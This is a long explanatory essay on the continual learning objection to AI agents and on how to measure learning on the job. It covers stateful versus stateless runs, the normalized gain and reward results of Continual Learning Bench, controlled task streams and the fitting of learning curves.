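# How to test whether AI agents learn on the job

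## The continual learning objection and what would count as learning on the job

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it open files, search the web, write and run code, and send messages. Companies sell agents as a kind of worker, so people compare them with employees. A new employee often creates more work than she saves for the first few months, then improves as she learns about the firm, its customers and how her boss likes things done. People often point out that an agent starting its hundredth task for the same firm may know no more about it than it did at its first.

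The continual learning objection is the claim that AI agents cannot replace employees soon because they do not build up skill and context from their own work. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a LessWrong essay, researchers often mention this first when asked what AI still lacks. Learning on the job means doing later tasks better because of experience and feedback from earlier tasks in the same workplace. This can be measured, but it takes some care because the people who argue about it do not all mean the same thing by "learning".

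### Patel's objection

The best-known version of the objection comes from Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any mental work people do. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language model tools for his production work. He wanted them to make automatic transcripts readable, pick clips to post, and draft essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they suit language models about as well as any office work does. He rated the results five out of ten.

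Patel was bothered more by the lack of improvement than by the score of five itself. A person who turns in a stiff transcript is told why it is stiff, and the next one is better. Patel found no way to give a model feedback at that level. He could reword the system prompt (the standing instructions that go in ahead of every conversation), but that produced nothing close to the improvement he sees in people.

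Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Now suppose each student gets a single attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Patel thinks no notes, however good, would make this work. He tightened the example in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. The students now write the notes themselves, and there are infinitely many students, but he still thinks no text would let the next one play well on her first try. The change matters because many agents were by then keeping their own notes.

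Patel contrasts this with his own video editors, who became very good without a training course for each part of the job. They noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked. The nearest equivalent for a model is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. But someone would have to build a practice environment and a scoring method for every subtask in an editor's day.

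Patel accepts that models can learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it the result, and around the fourth paragraph it starts making good suggestions. It loses what it learned about his style when the session ends. Some agents try to keep part of what they learned by compressing a long session into a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this, but Patel reports that it would often undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it.

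### What can change in an agent between tasks

The session is the natural boundary because of how language models work. A language model is a very large network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that training adjusts the weights step by step until the network behaves usefully, and that they normally stay fixed after release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them.

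Anything the model picks up in a session comes from its input text, which has a maximum length called the context window. In-context learning is improvement that comes from this text while the model's weights stay the same, as in Patel's essay-writing session. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, assembles its input and stores its notes. The agent's persistent state is whatever it carries from one task to the next.

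| Part of the agent | What it holds | What happens when the next task starts |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The conversation, open files, corrections | It disappears unless the harness puts it back in |
| Notes | Facts, preferences and advice in files or a database | The harness or the agent looks up what seems relevant |
| Saved skills | Programs, templates and procedures the agent wrote | The agent can run them again |
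| Weights | General knowledge and ability from training | They are the same as before, unless someone retrains the model |

A product can seem to remember its user even though the underlying model hasn't changed. According to Transformer, Claude's memory of past chats is a separate database that the model reads as it would a web page.

The main reason not to retrain the model a little after each task is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights to fit something new tends to overwrite what they held before, suddenly and often badly. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago and still see it in large ones. To work around it, developers can mix old material in with the new, or leave the main weights alone and train a small extra set on top, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares the extra set to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work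 well for small changes but can't turn it into a manual on another subject. A model that updated on everything its users told it would also be easy to corrupt.

### A gap of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's essay, accepting most of it. He agrees that learning on the job is very useful, and he too doubts that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he rejects the claim that reinforcement learning cannot resemble the way people learn.

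Greenblatt guesses that people at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. A model could be trained on the same signals, but he thinks this would work less well than it does for a person, for two reasons. First, models judge their own work less reliably, and their judgment has to stay accurate even while they are being trained to satisfy it. An editor trained on its own flawed grading of its cuts would get better at satisfying that flawed grading. Second, models learn less from each example, which hurts most when feedback is rare. He considers both to be differences of degree and says that both are shrinking.

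A difference of degree can still be enormous. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each example as the best human learners do, with similar computation, a run of that size would immediately produce something vastly superhuman. He concludes that such efficiency must be out of reach for now, or must require far more computation per example than a brain uses.

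Still, the distinction matters for testing. If Greenblatt is right that the lack is one of degree, a careful test should find that present agents improve somewhat with experience and that their successors improve more. If the lack is one of kind, agents should show no improvement with experience, however capable the model gets. He also warns that most failures on useful tasks in mid-2025 happened because agents were confused or bad at acting on their own, and had little to do with learning. He suspected that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) would be enough for Patel's podcast chores, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

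### Six months in the context window

Other critics think all the learning can happen in the model's input. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that Patel has no good reason to require the technology to resemble humans. Language models reason differently from people, and Lambert thinks systems built on them will also learn continually in a different way. He expects more scale and more context to be enough.

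In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests practical workarounds. If four corrected paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a pile of corrected paragraphs. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimization, he could explain the reason for it in a comment next to the code, where the agent will read it each time, though Mowshowitz admits he did not know whether this worked yet. Mowshowitz is also confident that, with enough time and equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. Such a program can hold an ability that no paragraph of advice could convey. But someone has to write it, and Patel's complaint was that he had to do so much of the work. For Mowshowitz's answer to meet that complaint, the agent would have to write such programs itself.

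In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described in-context learning as something like human learning on the job, only a little weaker and shorter-term. He said that a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) can amount to days of human learning, and that making the context window longer is an engineering problem. He also said that people who use models for programming rarely complain that the model lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel replied that a codebase is an external memory which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that if reading the codebase gives the model what a new hire takes six months to absorb, then reading was enough.

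Both of them can be right, because the answer depends on how much of a job someone has already written down. Nearly all of a software job is written down, but nobody has recorded which digressions bore Patel's audience.

Six months is about 130 working days. If a million tokens covers five of them, which is a guess at what "days" means, the whole period needs 26 million tokens. Transformer put the longest context windows of January 2026 at one to two million, so on this estimate six months would not fit. Video takes even more tokens. Patel reckons an hour of it takes about a million, so the raw recording of a three-hour interview would overflow the window.

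A model also has to store a working record, called the KV cache, for every token of its input. Patel gives 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. At that rate, 26 million tokens take up about 8 terabytes for one worker at one firm, though newer designs can store less.

### Patel's answer: back to the weights

A year after the first essay, Patel stated the context-window view fairly before answering it in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He argues that an ever-growing record does not scale and is the wrong kind of memory anyway. An experienced employee has compressed her working days into intuitions rather than keeping a transcript of them, and that compression helps her handle new cases. Patel concludes that the learning has to go back into the weights.

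Patel acknowledges that updating weights takes far more data than learning in context. The online learning systems that companies have shipped each learn a single task from a great many users. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, updates on over 400 million requests a day, all used to learn which edits people accept. One workplace produces far less data, and what an agent must learn there is specific to that workplace. Learning on the job therefore requires a system that needs as few examples as in-context learning and stores what it learns as compactly as weights do. Patel sees no shipped product that does both.

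Patel finds on-policy self-distillation the most promising candidate. The teacher is a model at the end of a long session, with everything it has picked up still in its input. The student is the same model without that input. The student attempts a task, and at each token, training compares the probabilities the student and teacher give to the possible next tokens, then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Nobody has to write an automatic score, and the student is corrected at every token instead of once at the end. Patel also describes a more speculative method he calls dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them.

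The argument that notes are not enough rests largely on the example of playing the saxophone, a bodily skill and so close to the worst case for written instructions. The example shows that some abilities cannot be taught through text, but not that editing, bookkeeping or handling complaints are among them. Patel himself conceded in 2025 that summaries would probably work better in software, which is mostly text. Whether notes are enough would have to be tested for each job.

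### The argument from what laboratories buy

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had made a different argument, based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. People do not practise using every program they might ever need before they start work. Patel concludes that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes this advance training pointless, or they will not, which means AGI is not close.

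Patel considers two replies. The first is that the laboratories may only be training an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn properly. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, and he notes that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. The second is that it may be cheaper to teach a skill once, centrally, than again at every firm. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company.

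The dilemma is too simple. A lab that expected to have models that learn well on the job in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this spring, and a model that starts with more skills has less to learn. The spending is decent evidence that the companies don't expect the problem to be solved within a product cycle or two, but much weaker evidence about what they expect in five years.

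Patel's example is better than the argument. A biologist described part of her work, which is looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. That is true for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, but each new small task would need another training pipeline, and people are valuable because they can learn such tasks without one.

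### Two questions under one name

The two camps are often answering different questions, one about whether an agent's work improves with experience and the other about whether its weights change. Transformer describes learning, at its core, as what happens when a model updates its weights, and by that definition an agent with fixed weights cannot learn. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which leaves the mechanism open. The same split appears in the comments on Lambert's essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. One reader insisted that continual learning means putting new conversations into the weights without damaging what they already hold. The reply, apparently from Lambert, was that more context, computing and tools would produce the behaviour without changing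 the weights.

Learning on the job and changes to a model's weights can each occur without the other. In Patel's essay-writing session, the model improved with no change to its weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported in November on work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, whose model edited some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but every session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one.

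Some work aims at both together. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) propose an offline phase in which a model moves what it recently took in from its short-term memory to its long-term weights. After Google Research publicized the method in October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reported that a model that learned to translate one new language after another lost almost nothing of the earlier ones. The other trials covered long-document recall, facts from passages and mathematics. These laboratory tests of memory and skill don't closely resemble a job. A service from the start-up Trajectory comes closer. Inc. Russia reported that it retrains open models on feedback from a customer's own work.

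A behavioural test, which gives an agent a series of tasks and scores its work, can show only whether the agent improves. Good notes and good retraining can produce the same behaviour. To find out whether the weights changed, testers must either rely on the developer's account or have access to the weights.

The test can still challenge Patel's claim about weights if the tester knows the weights stayed fixed. If an agent with only notes and saved programs improves as much over six months as a person does, weight updates were not necessary for that job. If its improvement levels off early, the result fits Patel's view, though bad notes or a poorly designed harness would produce the same curve.

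### Taking the video editor apart

Patel gave a criterion and offered an even bet on an AI meeting it by 2032. For any white-collar work, the AI must pick up the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" does. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would, and can act on that understanding. Nobody could score this criterion as it stands, but it can be split into parts that can be scored.

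"Quickly" refers to speed of learning, which is how many videos, or weeks, the editor takes to reach a given standard. Deep understanding refers to depth, which is how good the work is once it stops improving. Since Patel wants understanding the editor can act on, depth should be judged from the finished videos rather than from the editor's answers to questions about Patel's taste. Retention is implied too, because an editor who gets a correction in the second week and repeats the mistake in the twentieth does not have six months of useful experience. Retention can be measured as the share of old corrections the editor still follows without a reminder.

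"Easily", "organically" and "seamlessly" mostly describe the teacher's effort, which a test can easily leave out. Suppose two editors both reach eight out of ten after 50 videos, but Patel gives one five minutes of comments per video and the other an hour. He has spent about four hours teaching the first and 50 hours teaching the second, and he would not call them equal. The time an engineer spends building a practice environment should also count as teaching effort, as in the macrophage example.

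In 2026 Patel put a simpler version of the test to Amodei: in what year would Patel have no preference between a human editor and an AI, each with six months on his show? This version is easier to judge, but an AI could pass it without getting better from its own work, which is what the objection says agents cannot do. An AI that was superb on its first day and never improved would pass. So would one that worked as Amodei imagines, reading every past interview, the audience's reactions and the history of edits before it began. Patel might be delighted with either, and the second would certainly have learned something about his show, though not from its own work.

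The remaining part of the criterion is its range, "any white collar work". Taken literally, an agent fails if there is one occupation it can't learn, and no number of successes can establish that it passes. A usable version has to name the jobs in advance. The choice of jobs matters a lot because programming leaves a written record of the work, so an agent that passes there might still be hopeless at editing Patel's videos.

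## Separating learning from ability with a run that starts fresh each time

A high score is no evidence that an agent learned anything, since it may have been just as good on its first day. A rising score is only slightly better evidence, because the later tasks may be easier. Suppose an agent resolves 50 of 100 customer complaints in March and 70 of 100 in April. It may have learned how the firm handles refunds, or most of April's complaints may have been about late parcels, which anyone could have resolved.

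A flat or falling score is just as hard to interpret. *ContinualSkillBench* is a test with five sets of 100 linked subtasks, ordered by increasing difficulty, so an agent could learn a lot from the early subtasks and still score lower on the last ten than on the first ten.

Comparing two agents by their total scores doesn't help either, since the total mixes what an agent learned with what its model could already do. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, imagined a very capable model alongside a much weaker one that improves steadily. The capable model would get the higher total, and the totals alone wouldn't show that the weaker one was learning.

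### The same tasks with and without memory

The remedy is to run the same agent through the same tasks twice and subtract.

1. Fix the model, the harness, the instructions and the budget for each task, and put the tasks in order.
2. Send the agent through all of them and let it keep its persistent state. This is the stateful run.
3. Send it through the same tasks again, and before each one wipe everything it picked up from the others. This is the stateless run.
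4. For each task, subtract the stateless score from the stateful score, then average the differences.

If the 37th complaint is hard, it is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out when the two scores are subtracted. The model's general ability cancels out for the same reason. The remaining difference comes from whatever the agent carried over from the first 36 complaints, plus chance. The first complaint gives some indication of how much chance matters, because neither run has anything to carry over yet and any difference there is luck.

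The wipe has to be thorough. If a tester leaves old drafts in a shared folder or forgets to switch off a product's memory feature, information leaks into the stateless run and the measured gain comes out too small.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark around this control. They call the score on each task its reward, r, and define the gain on task number t as

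gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

Some of their tasks pay out in poker winnings and others in forecast accuracy, so raw gains can't be averaged across them. They therefore divide by the room for improvement that the agent had when it started fresh:

normalized gain = (average stateful score − average stateless score) ÷ (highest possible score − average stateless score)

Normalized gain is the improvement from experience divided by the gap between the fresh-start score and a perfect score. The measure comes from education research, where Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of physics tests taken by about six thousand students.

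An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Agent A scores 0.60 in the stateful run and 0.40 in the stateless run, where the highest possible score is 1. Its gain is 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, for a normalized gain of 33%. Agent B scores 0.80 in the stateful run and 0.75 in the stateless run, so it gains 0.05 out of a possible 0.25, or 20%. B is better at the work, so a firm that needs it done this month should pick B. But A learned more, and if the firm expects a long series of similar tasks, it has some reason to watch whether A catches up.

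Dividing an agent's gain by its room for improvement is fair to agents that start out strong, but it exaggerates small changes near the top of the scale. An agent that scores 0.95 fresh and 0.90 with its memory has lost five points, but its normalized gain is −100%. A benchmark that uses this measure needs tasks on which a fresh agent does poorly.

### What makes a task stream usable

Asawa says the question people asked him most often was whether you could test for learning by having an agent do an existing benchmark's problems in a row. He answers that the designers of ordinary benchmarks deliberately make the problems independent of each other. He has taken some of the exams in the American competition series that AI companies use to test mathematics, and he says solving problem one probably won't make you much better at problem two. You therefore can't conclude anything about an agent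 from a gain of zero on such a benchmark.

Asawa and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a task stream:

- **Headroom.** A fresh agent must score well below the maximum, and what it lacks must be specific to this stream, so that a model with more general knowledge can't simply do without the experience.
- **Shared hidden structure.** The tasks must have something in common that the agent can discover and reuse, such as the layout of a codebase, and nobody tells the agent what it is.
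- **Informative feedback.** Working on the early tasks must produce observations that help with later ones, such as error messages, failed tests or scores.

The benchmark has six streams with 301 tasks in total.

| Stream | Tasks | What the agent can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied channels accurately |
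| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Where things are in two open-source Python projects | Fixing each bug in few steps |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | How patients' traits predict survival from a fictional disease, across five differently coded studies | Beating a forecast that gives every group the study's average |
| Database Exploration | 40 | The layout and quirks of an unfamiliar database | Answering correctly after few queries |
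| Exploitable Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Growth rates and price effects at three furniture stores | Accurate five-year forecasts |

Several streams also include concept drift. Halfway through the database stream, for instance, a migration changes part of what the agent has learned.

Radio monitoring meets the headroom condition almost perfectly. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, and an agent that sees only the latest scan will miss the silent ones no matter how capable it is. Subtracting gain from reward in the published results gives every system the same stateless score, about 0.22 out of 1. Poker is further from the ideal because a better player wins more without learning anything. Starting fresh on every hand, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won about 44 big blinds (the unit of the larger compulsory bet) over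 the 120 hands, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317. An expert who knew the opponents would have won about 1,139, so both had room to improve. The stateless score has to be subtracted from each system's reward to keep differences in poker ability out of the result.

Two of the researchers reviewed each stream, and then two or three experts from the field checked its specification. They judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early tasks would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. The experts spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review. Asawa and colleagues then ran nearly every system five times on each stream, shuffling the tasks within each stage where the design allowed, so that the result would not depend on one lucky order. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, mostly got a single run because of cost.

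### The results of June 2026

The researchers tested twelve combinations of a model and a way of keeping state. The simplest way, full history, keeps everything the agent has seen and done in its input for as long as it fits. In the notepad systems, the model writes its own notes, which the harness adds to its input at the next step. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant each time, and ACE keeps a playbook and revises it after each task. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

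Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest normalized gain, 25.4%. Claude Code came second at 23.9%, and the notepad system reached 18.2%, both using the same model. ACE, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 for a full run, about twice as much as Sonnet with its full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory.

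That conclusion holds for ACE, and for the notepads on Sonnet and GPT-5.4. But on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than full history, with a gain of 9.4% against 6.2% and a higher reward. The evidence against Mem0 is also weak. With GPT-5.4, full history gained 20.1% and Mem0 gained 20.2%, with margins of error of nine and six points respectively. Claude Opus 4.7 with full history gained 19.5%, less than Sonnet, which is smaller and less expensive.

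Asawa had some intuitions about why elaborate memory helped so little. A system that uses more computation to learn can fill its input with irrelevant material. A system that has written something down may also stick to it, so new information requires it to revise a firmly worded note rather than just read the latest evidence. He called this an open question, and the benchmark doesn't settle it.

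The average also hides enormous differences between streams. The table below works out percentages for two of the systems from the totals that Asawa and colleagues give for each stream. Normalized reward, in the last column, measures the stateful score against a common starting point, which is the stateless score of GPT-5.4:

normalized reward = (average stateful score − GPT-5.4's average stateless score) ÷ (highest possible score − GPT-5.4's average stateless score)

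| Stream | Sonnet 4.6, full history: normalized gain | Sonnet 4.6, notepad: normalized gain | Sonnet 4.6, notepad: normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Codebase Adaptation | 23% | 8% | −7% |
| Cohort Studies | 7% | 16% | −79% |
| Database Exploration | 25% | 11% | 16% |
| Exploitable Poker | 3% | −25% | −2% |
| Sales Prediction | 71% | 75% | 70% |
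| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 3.5% |

The winning 25.4% depends heavily on the sales stream, which has only twelve tasks. Without it, the average over the other five streams is about 16%. The sales stream also favors the stateful agent. Each year the agent receives the past year's figures for one store, and the firm's data warehouse deletes the older exports. The stateful agent keeps its working folder and can pool several years from several stores, while the stateless agent has to forecast from a single store and a single year. Much of the gain there may come simply from having kept the files, which still counts as learning on the job because a human analyst would keep them too.

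All twelve systems had positive gains on the radio, database and sales streams, where the early tasks supply facts or data that an agent can store and look up. In poker and the survival studies, the agent has to form a judgment from misleading or noisy evidence. In poker, five of the twelve did worse with their state than without it, and in the survival studies, seven did. The notepad system on Sonnet won about 317 big blinds when it started every hand fresh and 115 when it kept notes. Three streams of one kind and two of the other are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what we would expect from Patel's argument about the limits of notes.

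### How a system can gain 18.2% and score 3.5%

Judging by its two averages, the notepad system apparently learned a good deal but ended up hardly better than GPT-5.4 with no memory. The survival studies explain most of this discrepancy. The notepad system's scores over all twenty tasks added up to −1.579 when it started fresh and −0.784 when it had its notes. A negative score means that its forecasts were worse than giving every group of patients the same average. The highest possible total is 3.24, so the notes closed 0.795 of the 4.819 gap between the fresh-start total and the maximum, a normalized gain of 16%.

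GPT-5.4 scored 0.994 on the same studies when it started fresh. Against that baseline, the notepad system's −0.784 is a large drop, and its normalized reward is −79%. This stream contributes about −13 points to the six-stream average. The notepad system averages 20% on the other five.

Gain and reward give different results because gain compares the system with its own run that starts fresh each time, which did terribly here, while reward compares every system with the same outside reference. Reward is more useful for someone choosing a system to do the work.

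The same Sonnet model without the notepad scored 0.577 on the survival studies when starting fresh. The notepad system improved with experience but still finished well below that score. The notepad's extra instructions may have confused the model, or it may just have had a bad run. In either case, a good part of the "learning" on this stream was recovery from a poor start, and a hospital choosing between the two would be better off using the plain model with no memory.

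### Newer models

Every model in the June results is now at least one generation old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still ranked the same twelve systems, although the company's other leaderboards already included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some figures have changed since the paper. The best gain is now 24.1%, which Sonnet 4.6 reaches both with its full history and in Claude Code. On GPT-5.4, Mem0 is now ahead of full history, 22.4% to 18.9%, which further weakens the case against memory systems. The notepad system on Sonnet still gains 18.2%, but its reward is now 13.2%.

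The nearest available figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from a different test. At the model's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that it had Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 play *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building card game, with and without files for notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often.

This comparison of gains is the right kind of evidence, and it suggests that newer models make better use of their own notes. But the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because the files could have helped Opus 4.8 by only one point and Fable 5 by only three. It also doesn't show that notes from one game helped in the next, since notes can help a player keep track of a single long game.

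Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model has sections on dozens of capability tests but none on Continual Learning Bench. The shortcomings it lists include a case where Claude risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. An agent can have the right information in memory and still not benefit from it because it doesn't check.

### Where the subtraction misleads

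A poor stateless score makes gain look good, as it did for the notepad system in the survival studies. Asawa accepts the objection that a system could start out dumb, improve, and look great. He answers that no single number measures learning, so the benchmark reports gain, reward and cost together. A careful reader can then notice a weak starting score, but headlines usually include only one number. A stricter rule would be to compare each stateful run with the best stateless score that the same model gets in any harness. Under that rule, the notepad system would have had a negative gain in the survival studies.

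The stateless score is also less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The researchers ran each stateless baseline only once, reasoning that a fresh agent's results can't depend on the order of the tasks. But a model can still play the same poker hand differently on two attempts. The margins for gain are the same as those for the stateful score, so they leave out this variation in the baseline. GPT-5.4's stateless poker winnings ranged from about 65 to 142 big blinds across five harnesses. Some of that spread may be a real effect of the harness, but it is wider than any gain or loss that GPT-5.4 showed in poker. Five stateless runs for each stream would have been a small addition given the claims based on these results.

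By its later tasks, a stateful agent with its full history is also reading a lot of text that the stateless agent never sees. Some of that text is knowledge of the workplace, which is what the test is meant to measure. But worked examples can also help a model in ways unrelated to the workplace, such as by showing what format an answer should take. A long input can also hurt performance by making the relevant part harder to find.

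A third run would separate these effects by giving the agent the same amount of history from a different workplace. If a bookkeeping agent does as well with another firm's records as with its own firm's, it has learned what bookkeeping tasks look like and very little about its employer. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) includes a similar control, called capacity-matched retrieval, which lets the agents being compared look up the same amount of material. Continual Learning Bench has no run that uses history from a different workplace.

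It also has no human baseline. The experts judged the streams learnable by reviewing the specifications, but nobody has published scores for a person working through them. Snorkel AI says it is working on human baselines for some of the streams. Until those exist, nobody knows how high a good learner would score, but it would be below 100%, so 25.4% is more than a quarter of what a good learner would manage. A perfect score in the codebase stream requires fixing every bug in a single step. An engineer who knew the project thoroughly would still have to open a file, change it and run a test, and if that took her five of the 40 steps allowed, she would score 0.90. The maximum poker score assumes a player who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand, before there is anything to learn from.

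The benchmark also doesn't settle the dispute about weights, because none of the twelve systems changed its weights. According to Snorkel AI's account of his talk, Asawa said this was because the work needs a lot of computing hardware and because he doubts that many existing methods would show much learning on realistic tasks. He still expects methods that change weights to win in the long run, with notes and context providing the easy improvements over the next year or two. So where full history won, it beat only other ways of storing text, and only over short streams, the longest of which has 120 tasks. Asawa asks whether full history would get worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks, and six months of office work would not fit in the context windows described earlier.

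### Controlled task streams

A single gain for a whole stream of tasks can hide opposite effects. Suppose an agent's experience adds ten points to its score on half of the tasks and takes ten points off its score on the other half. Its overall gain is zero, the same as for an agent that ignored its memory. To tell the two agents apart, the tester has to know which earlier tasks should help with which later ones.

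In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of learning agents lack this information. Many actually test whether an agent can find things in long conversations or documents. More recent ones give agents tasks in sequence, but often with little analysis of how the tasks are related, which makes the results hard to interpret. Shu and colleagues build their streams to test whether an agent accumulates experience it can reuse, improves over time, and avoids interference from experience that doesn't apply. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine learning research, the streams cover coding, deep research and language reasoning, and they test both memory and whether an agent can combine what it learned in separate tasks.

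In a made-up stream of bookkeeping tasks, an agent learns how a firm codes travel expenses in one task and which exchange rate the firm uses in another. Several tasks later, it has to enter the costs of a trip abroad, which requires both. If it fails, the tester can repeat the two simpler tasks. If the agent still gets them right, it has kept the knowledge but failed to combine it; otherwise, it has lost the knowledge. The tester can also insert a block of payroll tasks unrelated to travel. If the agent then starts applying payroll codes to hotel bills, its experience is interfering with its work. With a shuffled list of the same tasks, the tester would see all three failures only as a low average score.

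*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes such a stream with K families of tasks and a schedule of weights. At each position in the stream, a family's weight is the probability that the next task comes from that family. A shuffled list is the special case in which the weights never change. By changing the weights, the tester can make travel expenses common in the first month, remove them in the second and bring them back in the third. The agent's score is its average performance on all K families over the whole stream. If the agent gets worse at travel expenses while learning payroll, the loss counts at every later position until it relearns them, even if no travel task comes up in the meantime.

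*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* provides some experimental evidence that interference matters. It used twelve rounds of code repair in which the same families of bugs kept returning, with hidden tests at fixed points to check performance on every family. The experiment held constant which skills the agent proposed, which it accepted and which tasks it completed. It varied only whether the agent could call up a saved skill for every kind of bug or only for the family in which it had learned the skill. That alone decided whether a skill that worked well in its own family raised or lowered overall performance. An agent with a gain near zero may therefore have learned something useful but be applying it to the wrong tasks, which is probably much easier to fix than an inability to learn.

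## Measuring a learning curve over a series of tasks in one workplace

An average gain measures how much an agent's experience helped over a whole stream of tasks, but not when it helped. Suppose two bookkeeping agents each gain ten points on average over 60 tasks. One picks up a useful fact on the first task and stays ten points ahead of its fresh-start score from then on. The other starts with no advantage and gradually builds a 20-point lead by the end. Only the second is still improving. To tell them apart, a tester has to plot a learning curve, which shows performance against task number.

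### Collecting the data

1. Choose work that recurs in one workplace, such as 60 expense claims at one firm. The tasks should share rules and habits, but no answer should be reusable as it stands.
2. Freeze the model version, the harness, the instructions and the budget. If the developer swaps in a better model after task 30, the curve jumps although the agent has learned nothing.
3. Draw up several different orders of the same tasks, and send the agent through each one from a clean start.
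4. Score the agent's first attempt at each task, before it gets any feedback on that task.
5. Record the score, the time and the cost of every task.
6. Average the results at each position across the orders, plot them, and fit a curve.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) takes existing benchmark tasks that share an environment, such as one code repository, and puts them in a random order. The agent makes several rounds of attempts at each task and adapts after every round, but only the first round counts. An agent that learns that three tests failed and then fixes the failures has improved on that one task. If later rounds counted, that improvement would look like learning from earlier tasks.

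### Reading the fitted curve

Single scores jump around, so the tester fits a smooth line through them. A reasonable choice is a curve that rises quickly at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling:

score on task t = P − (P − S) × e^(−(t − 1)/T)

S is the starting level, P is the plateau, and T sets the speed of learning. After T further tasks, the agent has made about 63% of the improvement from S to P. The slope at the start is (P − S)/T per task.

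Here are three invented agents.

| Agent | Starting level | Plateau | T | Score on task 6 | Score on task 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 20 tasks | 47% | 69% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 6.7 tasks | 45% | 50% |
| C | 68% | 68% | none | 68% | 68% |

The starting level reflects what the model and harness could already do on the first day. C starts highest, and a firm might sensibly hire it, but it learns nothing. The slope is how fast the agent's work improves with experience. A and B start with the same slope, 1.5 points per task, and after six tasks no realistic test could tell them apart. The plateau is how good the work is once experience stops helping, which is the depth in Patel's criterion. B's low plateau might come from a weak model, or from notes that hold simple facts but nothing subtler. It could also come from marking that rejects correct answers on half the tasks.

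The plateau, P, is the most interesting of the three numbers and the easiest to get wrong. If the tester stops while the scores are still rising, the formula will still produce a value for P, but the data barely constrain it. The tester has to continue the stream until the curve has visibly flattened, or else report only a slope and a lower limit on the plateau.

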